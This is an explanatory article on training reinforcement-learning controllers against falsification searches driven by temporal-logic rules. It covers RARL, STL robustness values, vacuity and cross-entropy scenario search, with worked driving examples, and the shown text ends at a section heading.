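# Temporal-logic falsification as the adversary in training reinforcement-learning controllers

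## Why train a controller against an adversary, and why is the adversary's reward hard to write?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to control something, using a numerical reward to measure success. Researchers use it to train controllers for walking robots, car brakes and ships, mostly in simulation. Such a controller can do well in the situations it trained on but fail in new ones. One line of research therefore trains controllers on situations chosen to make them fail. Usually a second learning program, the adversary, chooses these situations and earns reward when the controller does badly. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) proposed using a search algorithm as the adversary instead. The algorithm takes a written rule, such as "never collide with the car ahead", and looks for circumstances in which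 the controller breaks it.

### Learning from reward

The simplest controller in that study is a braking assistant that follows another car along a straight lane. Twenty-five times a second it receives the *state*: the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed, its own speed and both accelerations. It answers with an *action*, here an acceleration. The simulator moves both cars forward and returns a *reward*, which is −1 if the car has hit the one in front or is driving backwards, and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is an *episode*; it ends after 20 seconds at the latest, or earlier if there is a crash. The *policy* is the function from states to actions, in practice a neural network. Learning means adjusting the network's weights so as to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less:

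$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Each reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ depends on a single moment. That is harmless for collisions and awkward for some traffic rules.

To adjust the weights, Wang and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. During training the policy is random: it assigns probabilities to actions and draws one. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates the *advantage* $\hat A_t$ of every action it took, meaning how much better things went than the policy's average from that state. It then makes the good actions likelier and the bad ones less likely, in several passes over the same batch of data. Repeated passes can carry the new policy far from the one that produced the data, with ruinous results, so PPO takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's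 new probability to its old one and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action that turned out well brings no further gain once that probability has risen by 20 per cent. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

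### The situations a policy never meets

PPO learns only from its training episodes, so the braking assistant can learn to handle emergencies only from episodes that contain one. An uneventful episode gives zero reward at every step, which provides no basis for preferring one action to another.

A simulator can drive the other cars by a fixed formula, but then they all behave alike, and a policy easily overfits to that behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead used recordings of real drivers, whose behaviour varies more. The recordings came from the HighD dataset, which has 16.5 hours of drone video from six places on German highways and more than 45,000 km of vehicle trajectories. Each recording covers 420 metres of road and shows a vehicle for a median of 13.6 seconds. The researchers thought a critical situation was unlikely in so short a stretch, so they lengthened the scenarios. Traffic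 data often contain only typical behaviour and leave out rare events, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use the title phrase for the difficulty that safety-critical events are rare and occur in a high-dimensional space of variables.

Random inputs vary more than recorded ones, but they aren't directed at the current policy's weaknesses. A fixed list of hard cases becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. An adversary that changes along with the policy avoids both problems.

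### Two policies against each other

The best-known method of this kind is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. It addresses the gap between a simulator and the real world. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real robot heavier, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. RARL treats all these differences as extra forces on the robot. Higher friction, for instance, is a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. If a policy withstands well-chosen forces, it should also withstand the differences they imitate.

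Since no one can sample every possible push, RARL trains a second policy, the adversary, to choose the pushes. At each time step, both policies observe the same state and act. The first might move the robot's joints while the adversary pushes at points the designer has fixed, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The simulator combines the two actions and returns a reward $r$. The first policy receives $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

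The algorithm updates the policy for a number of iterations while holding the adversary fixed, then updates the adversary while holding the policy fixed, and repeats this until neither changes much. If the adversary never changed, the policy could learn to counter only its particular pushes. The designer also limits the adversary's force. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning when that limit is zero, but no policy could do the task if the adversary were unreasonably strong. Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017 that very large forces make learning unstable.

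They tested RARL on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving four simple bodies that run, swim, hop or walk. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. On the four locomotion tasks, average reward was higher with the adversary, even in tests where no adversary applied forces. RARL's best policy scored higher than the best policy trained without an adversary at running (5,444 against 5,093) and walking (5,854 against 5,418), the same on the pendulum, and slightly lower at swimming (354 against 358) and hopping (3,590 against 3,614). For the hopper, the adversary seems to have made bad training runs rarer without improving the best one.

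The more telling tests changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground after training. The RARL policies generally kept more of their reward than the baseline did, although Pinto and colleagues measured this only in simulation. They also found that when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the policy could have countered it by slowing down. The adversary learned this tactic without being programmed to use it, from a reward that was just the negative of the policy's.

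### The trouble with a zero-sum game

The adversary's reward can be the negative of the controller's, which makes the game zero-sum. Wang and colleagues argue that training then has to find an equilibrium, but that if the game is not zero-sum, somebody has to design the adversary's reward.

The equilibrium in question is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing alone. If $R(\mu,\nu)$ is the reward that policy $\mu$ collects against adversary $\nu$, the pair satisfies

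$$R^{*} = \max_\mu \min_\nu R(\mu,\nu) = \min_\nu \max_\mu R(\mu,\nu)$$

Finding the equilibrium exactly takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of available actions, which rules it out for a robot with continuous forces at several joints. RARL's alternating updates avoid this by approximating the equilibrium. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, write that such updates perform well in practice but do not guarantee convergence, and that several studies have found RARL failing to converge to good solutions.

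It can go wrong in remarkably simple systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study one whose state is a single number $x$, which the controller should keep near zero. Left alone, $x$ grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The controller has one parameter $K$ and the adversary one parameter $L$, and together they change the factor to

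$$2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$$

The system is stable as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1. With $K=-4.6$ and an idle adversary ($L=0$), the factor is 0.63, so the system starts out stable. If $K$ is then frozen while the adversary improves, $L$ keeps increasing because there is no best value at which it would stop. Once $L$ passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and $x$ grows without bound. Yet a stable equilibrium exists nearby, at $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$, where the factor is 0.36. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so noise in the data cannot explain the divergence.

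A better starting point doesn't necessarily help. The adversary does have a best answer to $K=-6.6$, but when the controller then learns against that frozen answer, it can also drive the system out of the stable region. The cost function subtracts the adversary's effort from the controller's cost, so against an adversary frozen at a large effort, the controller can lower its cost by letting $x$ grow.

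Zhang and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to solve the adversary's problem completely before every small update of the controller. They prove that this converges for linear systems if the initial controller already withstands the worst disturbance. There is still no such theory for neural networks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning (2026)* replaces RARL's updates with a method that has convergence guarantees under suitable conditions, but leaves a proof for its deep-learning version as an open problem.

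A second difficulty would remain even if the updates converged. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for machines that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The controller then spends its training in states it cannot recover from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted the states of a simulated walker during RARL training. In many of them the torso was low and the speed near zero, meaning the walker had already fallen and could learn very little from being pushed.

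Several repairs weaken the adversary. Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more rational as the policy improves. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning (2026)* limits the attack in each state so that the policy can still earn a fixed fraction of the reward at stake. It is unclear how much these repairs help. Wu and colleagues froze policies from several methods and trained a new adversary against each. On the walker task, the original RARL scored 258, the method of Reddi and colleagues 254, and Wu and colleagues' own method 300, with standard deviations of around 50 over five training runs. RARL did better in this comparison than its reputation suggests, so the equilibrium problem is a real weakness of the zero-sum approach but hardly rules it out.

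### The trouble with any other game

The alternative is to give the adversary a reward of its own. Wu and colleagues do this in a small way, with the reward $-(r + R(s))$, where $R(s)$ is a risk term that grows when a quantity such as torso height crosses a threshold, so that the adversary no longer gains by attacking a walker that is about to fall. Training fits the weights of the risks, but someone must still choose which quantities count as risks and set the thresholds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) abandons the zero-sum game more openly, partly because it can produce overly cautious policies. Its adversary optimises a weighted combination of two extreme scenarios for the policy, which is also a design decision, meant to keep the training hard but solvable.

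Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a traffic rule that forbids a vehicle from overtaking another on its right side except in congested traffic. Suppose we want an adversary that lures the policy into breaking this rule, and we try to write its reward as a function of the current state. No single state shows the violation, because it consists of a sequence of events: the car is first behind the other, then alongside it on the right, then in front, with no congestion at any point. Driving behind another car in the lane to its right is legal. Being ahead of it and to its right is also legal, and is where a driver ends up after overtaking properly on the left and pulling back in.

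With enough effort, an engineer could write this reward by hand. They could add a memory to the state that records where the manoeuvre began, reward the adversary for each stage so that it has a signal to learn from, and cancel the reward when traffic is dense. They would then have to tune the amounts, check that the adversary doesn't collect the rewards for early stages without ever producing a violation, and start again for the next rule. The zero-sum game avoids this work by giving the adversary the negative of the policy's reward, but any rule missing from the policy's reward is then missing from the adversary's too.

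The same rule is easy to write in temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" that can describe the order of events. Wang and colleagues therefore propose to give the adversary a temporal-logic formula, the *specification*, in place of a reward function. An algorithm treats the current policy and its simulator as a black box and searches for a *scenario* in which the resulting trajectory violates the specification. A scenario consists of the initial conditions and the inputs that drive the rest of the environment. For the braking assistant, these are the position and speed of the car ahead and its acceleration over time. The search is called *falsification*, and a scenario that succeeds, together with its trajectory, is a *counterexample*. A number computed from the formula guides the search by measuring how close each trajectory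 came to a violation. The policy then trains on the scenarios found, and the search starts again on the improved policy, so the opponent still changes as the policy learns but is no longer a second neural network with a reward to maximise. Wang and colleagues named the method falsification-based RARL, or FRARL, and tested it on highway driving. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to ships.

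## How does a temporal-logic rule become a number that a search can minimise?

A falsification algorithm runs the policy in one scenario after another, choosing the next scenario after each run. Knowing only whether the rule was kept or broken gives it little help with that choice. A good policy keeps the rule in nearly every run, and the verdict is the same whether the cars came within a metre of each other or stayed 50 metres apart. The formula therefore has to produce a number that falls as a trajectory gets closer to breaking the rule.

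### Writing the rule down

Temporal logic entered engineering through program verification, when Amir Pnueli introduced linear-time temporal logic (LTL) to specify how a system should behave over time. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that this framework suits programs better than physical machines. In LTL, time is an order of events without durations, states are discrete, and a behaviour either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Later, metric temporal logic (MTL) added durations, signal temporal logic (STL) added numerical quantities, and the *robustness value* replaced the yes or no with a signed number.

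The smallest formula is an *atomic predicate*, a statement about a single moment, such as "the gap exceeds 5 m". Larger formulas combine predicates with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "and" (∧) and "if A then B" (A → B), which is shorthand for "not A, or B". Three further operators refer to the time after the current moment:

- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
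- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
- $\varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$, "until": $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment before that.

Without a subscript, an operator covers the whole remaining trajectory. "Eventually $\varphi$" is the same as "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is the same as "not eventually not $\varphi$", so a predicate $\mu$, "not", "or" and "until" are enough to build everything else:

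$$\varphi ::= \mu \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

The specification that Wang and colleagues gave their adversary uses very little of this language. It is $G(\neg\text{collision} \land \neg\text{reverse})$: at no time may the car hit the one in front or drive backwards. The ban on overtaking on the right needs "until" as well. One way to write it is

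$$G\,\neg\big(\text{behind} \land (\text{behind}\; U\; (\text{right} \land (\text{right}\; U\; \text{front})))\big)$$

where the three words stand for our car's position relative to the other car, and each also requires that traffic is not congested. The formula forbids only the sequence and permits each position on its own.

MTL and STL treat time in almost the same way. STL took its operators from a version of MTL that excludes time bounds consisting of a single instant. They differ in their predicates. In MTL a predicate is a label such as "collision", and a separate map assigns to the label the set of states in which it is true. In STL it is an inequality $f(x) > c$, where $f$ is a function of the state. Wang and colleagues use MTL, while Müller and colleagues use STL for their ships but remark that other temporal logics with a numerical interpretation would also work.

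### From true and false to a margin

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) begins with two signals that satisfy the rule that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One of them only just satisfies it, and adding a little noise makes it fail. The paper therefore measures how much a signal can change before the verdict flips. A formula divides all possible signals into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, and a signal's *robustness degree* is its distance from the set it is not in. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any one moment. Every signal inside a tube of that radius around the original signal gets the same verdict.

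Nobody can compare a signal with every possible violation, so Fainekos and Pappas compute an estimate from the predicates upwards. Each predicate contributes a *signed distance*, which depends on whether the current state lies inside the set where the predicate is true. Inside the set, the value is the distance to the nearest point outside it. Outside the set, the value is minus the distance to the set. For "the gap exceeds 5 m", a gap of 6 m gives +1 and a gap of 4 m gives −1.

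Donzé and Maler have a neat way of explaining how these distances combine. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Then "not" is a change of sign, "or" is the larger of two numbers and "and" is the smaller. "Always" is an "and" over many moments, hence a minimum over time, and "eventually" is a maximum. So far this is ordinary logic in a different notation. If the predicates now supply real numbers instead of ±1, the same rules produce the robustness value $\rho$. For a trajectory $x$ and a starting moment $t$, the STL version is

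$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x)>c,\;t) &= f(x_t)-c\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\;t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\;t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\lor\varphi_2,\;t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\;t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]}\varphi_2,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\,\min_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
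\end{aligned}
$$

For "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", each moment $t'$ at which $\varphi_2$ could take over from $\varphi_1$ gets a score, which is the lower of how well $\varphi_2$ holds at $t'$ and how well $\varphi_1$ held beforehand. The value of the whole formula is the highest of these scores. "If A then B" is defined as "not A, or B", so its value is $\max(-\rho(A), \rho(B))$.

In STL the predicate's value is $f(x)-c$, which need not be a distance in space. Donzé and Maler give the example $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$. At the point (0, 0) its STL value is −2, but the straight-line distance to the boundary is about 0.89. Doubling both sides of the inequality would double the STL value without changing which trajectories satisfy the formula. Whoever writes the specification therefore also chooses a scale, which matters once a formula contains several predicates.

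### A worked example

Suppose a simulator records the gap to the car ahead once a second, as 20, 14, 9, 6, 7, 9 and 12 metres. The *distance rule* is $G(\text{gap} > 5)$. The *recovery rule* is $G(\text{gap} < 10 \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,\text{gap} > 8)$, meaning that whenever the gap is below 10 m, it must exceed 8 m at that moment or within the next two seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
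|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Distance rule: gap − 5 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| "Not below 10": gap − 10 | 10 | 4 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| "Above 8 within 2 s": largest gap − 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recovery rule: larger of the two rows above | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The distance rule's score is the minimum of its row, which is 1 and occurs at 3 s, when the gap is smallest. The recovery rule's entry at 3 s is the larger of two scores. The gap is 6 m, so "not below 10" scores −4. From 3 s to 5 s the gaps are 6, 7 and 9 m, and the largest exceeds 8 m by 1, so the second score is 1 and so is the entry. The recovery rule's score is the minimum of the last row, which is also 1.

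If the smallest gap had been 4 m instead of 6 m, the distance rule would have scored −1 and failed, while the recovery rule would still have scored 1, since the gap reaches 9 m in time. If the gap had instead stayed at 7 m for one more second, the recording would have read 20, 14, 9, 6, 7, 7, 9. The distance rule would still have scored 1, but the largest gap in the two seconds after 3 s would have been 7 m, which is 1 m short, so the recovery rule would have scored −1.

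The same recording can be scored from 3 s against an "until" rule: "the gap stays above 5 m until it exceeds 10 m, within 3 s". The second condition could take over from the first at 3, 4, 5 or 6 s. These times score −4, −3, −1 and 1, and the rule's value is the highest of these, 1. If the deadline is shortened to 2 s, the 6 s option is excluded and the value drops to −1.

At 5 s and 6 s in the table, the two-second window runs past the last sample. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a software library for computing robustness values, defines the value in such cases using only the part of the window before the recording ends. That can produce a false alarm. If the recording had stopped at 3 s, the recovery rule would have scored −2 there, although the gap was about to recover. To avoid this, one can require the rule to hold only at times whose whole window was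 recorded. The library computes a formula's *temporal depth*, which is how far into the future its evaluation can reach, by adding up the upper time bounds of nested operators. With "always" restricted to the first four seconds, the recovery rule has a depth of 4 + 2 = 6 s, exactly the length of this recording, and its value is still 1.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates the formula. At zero, the verdict depends on whether the inequalities are strict. Despite the name "robustness", the value describes a single trajectory and doesn't measure how robust the policy is.

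The size of $\rho$ also gives a guarantee, which Donzé and Maler restate from Fainekos and Pappas. If the quantities inside the predicates all change by less than that size at every moment, the verdict stays the same. In the example, the gap could be off by anything less than 1 m at each of the seven samples and both rules would still hold. The guarantee is conservative, because the computed value can be smaller than the true distance to a violation. For example, the formula "the gap exceeds 5 m or it does not" can never be violated, but at a gap of 6 m its value is only $\max(1,-1) = 1$.

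Samples can also miss what happens between them. A gap of 6 m at 3 s and 7 m at 4 s could have dropped to 4.5 m in between. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a result for the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not be able to change by more than the robustness value allows between two samples, and the samples must be dense enough for the formula's time bounds. Wang and colleagues' driving simulator runs at 25 steps a second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap changes by 0.4 m per step, so a margin of 1 m would be reasonably safe.

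Falsification is now a minimisation problem. If $y(x_0,u)$ is the trajectory that the current policy produces from initial conditions $x_0$ when the input sequence $u$ drives the other car, the search looks for

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\; \rho\big(\varphi,\; y(x_0,u)\big)$$

The search doesn't need to find the true minimum, because any negative value indicates a counterexample. The formula supplies the objective, and many search algorithms can minimise it using only its value.

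### One moment can hide all the others

A minimum depends only on the smallest value. The distance rule scores 1 on the recording above because of the gap at 3 s, and a car that follows at 6 m the whole time also scores 1. Most people would consider the drive more dangerous if the gap at 2 s shrank from 9 m to 7 m, but the score would not change. A search that made this change would therefore have no indication that it was progress.

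Maxima cause a corresponding problem. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that all satisfy "eventually $x$ is positive" within some interval. One is positive for most of the interval, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak, so they get the same value. A slight delay would make the third signal violate the rule, but its value doesn't reflect this. The delayed recovery in the gap example has the same problem, since its margin is 1 m at every sample, yet one second's delay breaks the rule.

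To address this, Donzé and Maler define a second measure, *time robustness*, as how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. They also combine it with the spatial measure to give the margin in time that remains for a given margin in space. The driving and maritime studies both use only the spatial value, so their searches have the blind spots just described.

### Metres against metres per second

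The same masking happens between predicates, where the units make it worse. Suppose someone scores the specification $G(\neg\text{collision} \land \neg\text{reverse})$ with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second, and the car is moving forward at 2 m/s, 4 m behind the one in front. The "and" takes the smaller number, which is the speed, 2. Closing the gap to 3 m doesn't change the score, but slowing down lowers it, so the search would steer the car towards reversing. In kilometres per hour the speed is 7.2, so the gap of 4 becomes the smaller number and the search would steer the car towards a collision, even though the rule and the car are the same.

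Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, call this the scale problem, which arises when signals differ widely in magnitude. Müller and colleagues, whose rule mixes positions, headings and speeds, convert everything to time by dividing distances by the maximum speed, angles by the maximum turning rate and speed differences by the maximum acceleration. Each predicate's number is then roughly the time a vessel would need, under worst-case conditions, to switch the predicate between true and false.

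For the creeping car, assume a top speed of 40 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s². The gap now scores 4/40 = 0.1 s and the speed 2/10 = 0.2 s, so the gap sets the overall score, whatever units the engineer started with. Dividing by a positive constant never changes a sign, so rescaling affects where the search goes but not the verdict. The fix is still rough, because a car moving at 2 m/s would take two seconds to cover those 4 m, not a tenth of a second. A limit that suits fast traffic may therefore exaggerate the danger in slow traffic. The overall score is also still the smaller of the two numbers, so the larger one has no effect on it. ForeSee, a tool that Kötz and colleagues describe, instead manipulates the formula's syntax tree, the diagram of how its parts nest inside one another, and explores that tree as part of the search.

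### Rules that were never put to the test

An "if A then B" rule holds if A never happens, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*. A policy that cannot respond to an emergency still satisfies every such rule about emergencies as long as none occurs, and the robustness value $\max(-\rho(A),\rho(B))$ is positive.

The recovery rule happens to be a poor illustration. Any gap of at least 10 m is also above 8 m, so in the table the "then" part always decides the value. The effect is clearer when the two parts concern different things, as in an example that Yamaguchi and colleagues work through. One signal carries requests and another carries grants, and each counts as "on" at a level of 3 or more. The rule is

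$$G\big(\text{req} \ge 3 \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,\text{gnt} \ge 3\big)$$

so that a grant must follow every request within five time units. One can think of the request as the car ahead braking and the grant as our car's response. In one of their cases the request signal never rises above 2. The rule scores +1, the distance between the request and its threshold, and the number contains no information about how the system would have responded to a real request. In another case there is a request, 1 above the threshold, and the grant falls 2 short. The rule scores −1 and not −2, because the cheapest way to make the formula true would be to lower the request until it no longer counts. In both cases the number measures the scenario, when what matters for training is the policy's response.

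Ferrere, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-aware signal temporal logic*, proposed a remedy, IA-STL, which labels each variable as an input to the system or an output from it. The formula then yields two numbers instead of one. *Output robustness* measures how well the system responds to the inputs it actually got. *Input robustness*, which the RTAMT library calls input vacuity, measures how far the inputs were from testing the rule at all. Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), in an earlier paper on *RTAMT*, show that only the scoring of predicates has to change. If every variable is either an input or an output, it works as follows:

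| Predicate about | For output robustness | For input robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | +∞ if true, −∞ if false | its usual value |
| Outputs, alone or with inputs | its usual value | 0 |

The operators stay the same. For output robustness, the "if" predicate scores −∞ at a moment without a request. Its negation and the implication then both score +∞, so that moment does not affect the minimum that "always" takes over time. At a moment with a request, the negated "if" part scores −∞, so the maximum is the score of the "then" part. The result is the score of the worst response to any request, or +∞ if there was no request. For input robustness, the "then" part scores 0, so the implication scores 0 at any moment with a request and the distance to the threshold at any other moment. The minimum over time is 0 if a request ever occurred, and otherwise the smallest change that would have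 produced one.

If no request arrives, output robustness is +∞ and input robustness is +1, which distinguishes the run from one with a good response. If a request arrives and the grant falls 2 short of its threshold, output robustness is −2, the size of the system's own failure. If the grant exceeds its threshold by 3, output robustness is +3 and input robustness is 0.

Sorting by variable fails when the same quantity appears in both parts of a rule, as the gap does in the recovery rule. In the maritime rule, the vessel's own state helps determine both whether an encounter is taking place and whether the vessel has responded properly. Müller and colleagues therefore sort the predicates instead, treating those in the "if" part as inputs and those in the "then" part as outputs. On the original gap recording, the recovery rule then has an input robustness of 0 and an output robustness of 1.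 For a car that stays 20 m behind throughout, the ordinary robustness is 12, but the output robustness is +∞ and the input robustness is 10, because the gap was never within 10 m of triggering the rule.

With this way of sorting, input robustness depends on the policy as well as the scenario, because a policy may learn to steer the ship so that the encounter never develops. While a scenario is vacuous, Müller and colleagues minimise input robustness to bring the encounter about. Once it occurs, they minimise output robustness to make the policy's response fail.

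## How does the search find scenarios that break the rule?

To falsify a specification, the search looks for initial conditions and an input sequence, both from sets the engineer allows, that make the robustness value negative. A naive search picks scenarios at random until one violates the specification. A guided search uses the robustness values of earlier scenarios to choose the next one.

The search treats the policy and its simulator as one black box. The policy reacts to the other car at every step, so a braking manoeuvre that is harmless with one policy can cause a crash with another. Wang and colleagues switch off the policy's training-time randomness during the search. Otherwise the same scenario could end in a crash on one run and not on the next, and the search couldn't distinguish hard scenarios from crashes caused by chance.

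Each evaluation in a black-box search requires a full simulation and returns a single number that doesn't show which change to the scenario would lower it. However, Müller and colleagues note that black-box methods can be preferable even when the equations are known, for instance because the dynamics are too complex.

### Turning a signal into a few numbers

A driving scenario lasts up to 20 seconds at 25 steps a second, so the acceleration of the car ahead is a list of up to 500 numbers. Searching over all 500 separately is hard, and most of the lists are useless because independent random accelerations largely cancel out and the car jitters around a constant speed.

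The search is usually limited to *piecewise-constant* input signals. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) divides the duration of a scenario into $k$ equal intervals and holds the input constant within each. With four five-second intervals, six numbers define a driving scenario: four accelerations and the initial position and speed of the car ahead. The engineer sets a lower and an upper limit for each number.

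Describing each scenario with fewer numbers makes the search easier but excludes some scenarios. For example, if every acceleration lasts five seconds, the search cannot find a scenario in which a car brakes hard for one second and then speeds up again. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried intervals of 1, 5 and 10 seconds and observed that the length could strongly affect every algorithm they compared.

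The maritime search optimises more variables. It sets the other vessel's forward and angular acceleration at each of 80 time steps, which makes up to 160 numbers for a 20-minute scenario. Müller and colleagues draw the initial positions, courses and speeds at random and keep them fixed during the search.

Sometimes little searching is necessary. Kötz and colleagues start with a "corners-random" strategy, which randomly picks the lower or upper input limit for each time interval. For a car with four intervals, there are only 16 such signals, with full braking or full acceleration in each interval. Simple specifications often fail on such signals straight away.

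### The cross-entropy method on one variable

Wang and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*, which had outperformed plain random sampling on five benchmarks in an earlier study. It keeps a probability distribution over scenarios and shifts it towards the dangerous ones:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current distribution.
2. Simulate each one with the current policy and compute its robustness value.
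3. Rank the scenarios and keep the few with the lowest values.
4. Refit the distribution to the scenarios kept.
5. Repeat until the distribution settles, then draw the final scenarios from it.

The name comes from the refitting step. Let $\xi$ stand for a scenario, $p_\theta$ for the current distribution with parameters $\theta$, and $q$ for the unknown distribution that the method tries to approximate. The method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $p_\theta$ is from $q$:

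$$D(q,p_\theta)=\int \log\!\left(\frac{q(\xi)}{p_\theta(\xi)}\right) q(\xi)\,d\xi$$

Only the cross-entropy term, $-\int q(\xi)\log p_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi$, depends on $\theta$. Since $q$ is unknown, the search approximates it with the scenarios kept in step 3 and picks the $\theta$ that makes them most probable. If $p_\theta$ is a bell curve, that $\theta$ is the mean and standard deviation of those scenarios.

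Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the car ahead brakes at a constant rate $b$ until it stops. The policy reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². Our car covers 30 m before it starts braking and $30^2/(2\cdot 6)=75$ m while braking, 105 m in all. The car ahead covers $30^2/(2b)=450/b$ metres. The final gap is therefore

$$30+\frac{450}{b}-105=\frac{450}{b}-75$$

If $b$ is 5 m/s² or more, our car is at least as fast as the other car until both have stopped. The gap therefore never widens, and the final gap is the smallest. This smallest gap is the robustness value of the rule "the gap is always above zero".

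The search has none of these formulas and can only try values of $b$. Say it starts with a bell curve centred on 5.4 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.3, and draws four values:

| Braking of the car ahead (m/s²) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gap (m) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 6.8 | 2.6 |

None of these runs ends in a crash, but the robustness values show that harder braking is more dangerous. The search keeps 5.5 and 5.8 and moves the centre of the curve to their average, 5.65. If the standard deviation stays at 0.3, the chance that a draw exceeds 6, where the crashes begin, rises from about 2 to about 12 per cent. The next batch might be 5.4, 5.6, 5.9 and 6.1, with robustness values of 8.3, 5.4, 1.3 and −1.2. The run at 6.1 is a counterexample, because the car ahead stops after 73.8 m, which leaves our car 103.8 m of road when it needs 105, and our car hits it at just under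 4 m/s.

I kept the standard deviation fixed for a reason that matters in real searches too.

The standard deviation of 5.5 and 5.8 is only 0.15. If the search had also adopted this value, the chance of exceeding 6 would have been about 1 per cent, lower than at the start, and the search might have narrowed to harmless scenarios just short of the crash. Larger batches and more survivors reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues' version also combines bell curves with piecewise-uniform distributions, which can keep some probability on several separate ranges.

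### Other ways to choose the next scenario

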